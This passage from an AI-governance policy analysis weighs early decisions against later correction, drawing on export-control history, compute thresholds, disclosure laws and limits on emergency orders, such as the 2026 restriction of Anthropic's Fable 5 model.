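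The best historical test of deciding early and correcting later is an older US rule on fast computers. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to countries such as China, India and Russia. President Clinton had revised the controls four times since 1993, according to testimony to the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2000). In July 1999 the administration promised to review them every six months, according to the Bureau of Export Administration (2001).

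The reviews raised the number quickly. It stood at 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, according to GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. It rose to 85,000 in January 2001 and to 190,000 a year later, almost seven times the August 2000 level.

The changes didn't necessarily involve much investigation. The law required the president to justify each one to Congress, including its effect on national security. GAO found that the 2002 increase was "not adequately justified", according to IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions*. When GAO had earlier recommended further work, the Commerce and Defense departments replied that they were already reviewing similar issues, but they could provide no documents to show it.

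As with the encryption limits, companies wanted these reviews, because faster chips made the old limits stricter every year. AI developers have no such reason to want an outdated compute threshold changed, so reviewing it every six months might achieve much less.

Experts disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), one group of researchers wants the EU to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations because training runs have grown so much. That would exempt most of the Claude models released in 2026. The AI Act allows the change but has no formula for it.

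A formula would avoid repeated decisions but would fix a guess about the future. Suppose the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's order had halved every year. After three years it would have been about 1.3 × 10^25, close to the EU's number. If it had instead fallen sixfold a year, to match one estimate of algorithmic progress, it would have been about 5 × 10^23. That threshold would have covered a large number of models well behind the frontier, many of them harmless by then because defences had also improved.

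It may be better to leave the decision to people but change what happens if nobody makes it. Underhill and Ayres mention a proposal to follow an expired law with a deliberately unattractive one, so that legislators have to act. California could have its threshold drop to 10^25 on a set date unless the Legislature chooses another number. Companies that now benefit from inaction would have a reason to ask for a decision.

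Officials also need to know what evidence would justify a change. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) notes that it is unclear what evidence would lead the EU to add a system to its list of high-risk uses or remove one. But the paper also defends some vagueness, since officials who commit to a precise trigger may miss a danger that nobody anticipated.

### Asking for evidence before setting standards

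SB 53 relies on disclosure duties to gather evidence for later standards. As an example of what such duties might uncover, the working group cited ExxonMobil, whose researchers modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain.

The group's other example, tobacco, shows the risk of stopping at disclosure. By 1964 the US Surgeon General had formally linked smoking to lung cancer. The first federal rule, in 1966, required one line on each packet, saying smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line instead of a stronger warning. They also fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on packets. The weak federal rules, which the companies now had reason to defend, then overrode stronger state efforts.

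An AI disclosure law could have the same effect if Congress adopted it and barred the states from going further. Such a law is safer when it lets other governments add duties, as Illinois did by requiring audits, or sets a date by which legislators must decide on stricter standards.

Companies may also disclose less if officials use the information against them. The Atlantic Council article on the Fable 5 shutdown raises this risk for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under agreements with developers. It suggests that reviews shouldn't depend on what companies volunteer. Mandatory reports also reduce reliance on voluntary disclosure, but officials must still be able to tell when a company has left something out.

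### Deciding on narrow grounds

The law professor Cass Sunstein argued in *One Case at a Time* (1999) that judges should often decide only the dispute in front of them and avoid ambitious theories, an approach he called minimalism. If they are wrong, the error affects fewer people, and legislators keep more freedom to respond. Sunstein thought minimalism suited subjects where facts were changing quickly, including new communications technology.

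A broad early ruling can be better than a cautious one, even when a technology is young. In a 1996 case on indecent cable television, Justice Stephen Breyer's lead opinion declined to choose a general standard for speech on cable because the technology and the industry were changing. But a year later, when the Supreme Court struck down the Communications Decency Act's main bans, it gave speech on the internet full constitutional protection. That ruling has lasted and let companies plan around it.

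Sunstein accepted that narrow rulings make planning harder and may only move the decision to someone else. Justice Antonin Scalia had also argued, in a 1989 essay, that deciding each case on its own facts leaves a judge free to favour one side, because no general rule has to be followed when the next party is less sympathetic.

The June 2026 order restricting Anthropic's models had the faults that worried Scalia without the benefits that Sunstein wanted. It named one company, but cut off every foreign user and rested on a very broad reading of export law. A narrower order might have covered only the hacking tasks in Amazon's report, with a public explanation of why those tasks were dangerous. The European Commission can still choose a narrow decision in its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic. It could judge how the companies assessed models that they later sold, and postpone deciding whether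 the AI Act covers testing in general.

### Limits on emergency orders

The Atlantic Council's July 2026 article proposes rules for restricting a model that people are already using. Officials could still take emergency action, but they would have to justify it soon and repeatedly. CAISI would assess the danger, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the June order, could act only on CAISI's written finding.

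| Proposal | Effect if it had applied to the June order |
|---|---|
| Public criteria for restricting a model, with a notice period and an appeal | Anthropic could have checked Fable 5 against them before release |
| A written finding of broad, ongoing harm | Officials would have had to explain why Fable 5 was worse than similar models |
| The finding reaches four congressional committees within 48 hours | Members would have had it by the evening of Sunday 14 June |
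| The order expires after 30 days unless officials renew it with new evidence | None directly, because the department lifted the order after 18 days |

The written finding would probably have mattered more than the expiry date. According to Anthropic, CAISI later agreed that even Fable 5's original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, so CAISI might have refused to make the finding. The expiry date could still have weakened the government's position in the talks, since Anthropic would have known how long it had to hold out.

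Requiring a finding first could be dangerous in an emergency, because a model could keep helping attackers during a day spent on paperwork. Congress could let officials act at once and produce the finding within 48 hours, though the company would then suffer the shutdown before anyone had tested the evidence.

The proposal also doesn't require Congress to approve a renewal. Presidents have renewed sanctions emergencies for decades under a similar arrangement. Requiring new evidence would help only if somebody outside the department could reject it. Goitein recommends that national emergencies end after 30 days unless Congress votes to continue them. That is a much stronger limit, but a divided Congress might let a necessary restriction lapse.

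### What a temporary rule costs

A company has less reason to prepare for a rule that may soon disappear. The AI diffusion rule wasn't formally temporary, but companies that delayed preparing for it saved money when the Commerce Department dropped it. Underhill and Ayres cite the complaint that expiring tax credits for renewable energy discourage long-term investment. Similarly, a developer might write a report to satisfy a two-year AI safety law but not rebuild its test environment.

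A sunset clause also gives other governments less reason to copy a rule. Much of the benefit of copying comes from companies following the same rule in several places, and that benefit may be lost if the original rule expires. This helps keep a bad rule from spreading, but it also reduces a good rule's value as a precedent.

A policy can also continue after its legal authority expires, or expire when it should have continued. When US export-control legislation lapsed in 1983, the president kept the controls going under emergency powers. The federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004 after ten years, and its supporters have been unable to restore it. In both cases the result depended more on who held power than on a finding about whether the policy worked.

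A time limit is usually best placed on the part of a law most likely to go wrong. For example, a legislature can make the duty to report serious incidents permanent, so that companies build systems for it, but let the compute threshold expire. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) suggests that legislators rarely do this. Its survey of misinformation laws found few sunset clauses or mandatory reviews except in measures against COVID-19, which were expected to be temporary.

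### Will the correction spread as well as the mistake?

The case for acting early also depends on whether governments that copied a mistake later copy its correction. In the previous section's example, the first decision has a 30% chance of being wrong. An error causes a loss of 10 in each place it occurs, and the five possible copiers each add an expected loss of 6, so the total expected loss is 0.3 × (10 + 5 × 6) = 12. Investigating first prevents half of that loss, or 6, but adds a loss of 4, for a net gain of 2.

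Suppose the government acts at once and reviews the rule after two years. Losses build up evenly over ten years, so 80% of them would come after the review, which has an even chance of fixing any error. If the copiers make the same correction at the same time, the review prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.8 × 12 = 4.8. Acting first is then better than investigating first if the review costs less than 2.8, and its advantage is larger if delay is harmful. If only the first government corrects its rule, the review prevents an expected loss of just 1.2.

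Correcting a rule doesn't automatically correct the copies other governments have made of it. Biden's order let the Commerce Department update the order's threshold directly. California copied the number, but a state department can only recommend updates each year, and the Legislature has to pass them. New York and Illinois will keep SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident until they change their own laws, even if California corrects its definition. A state could instead refer to a definition that another body maintains, so that one correction applies in every state that refers to it, but it would give up some control over its own law.

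Deciding early is therefore safest when few others will copy the decision before its first review, or when those who copy it will hear about the correction and have a reason to adopt it. A confidential request for safety data from one company meets the first condition, because nobody else can copy it. A numerical threshold in a widely publicised law meets neither condition, so it deserves more study at the start even if legislators promise to revisit it.
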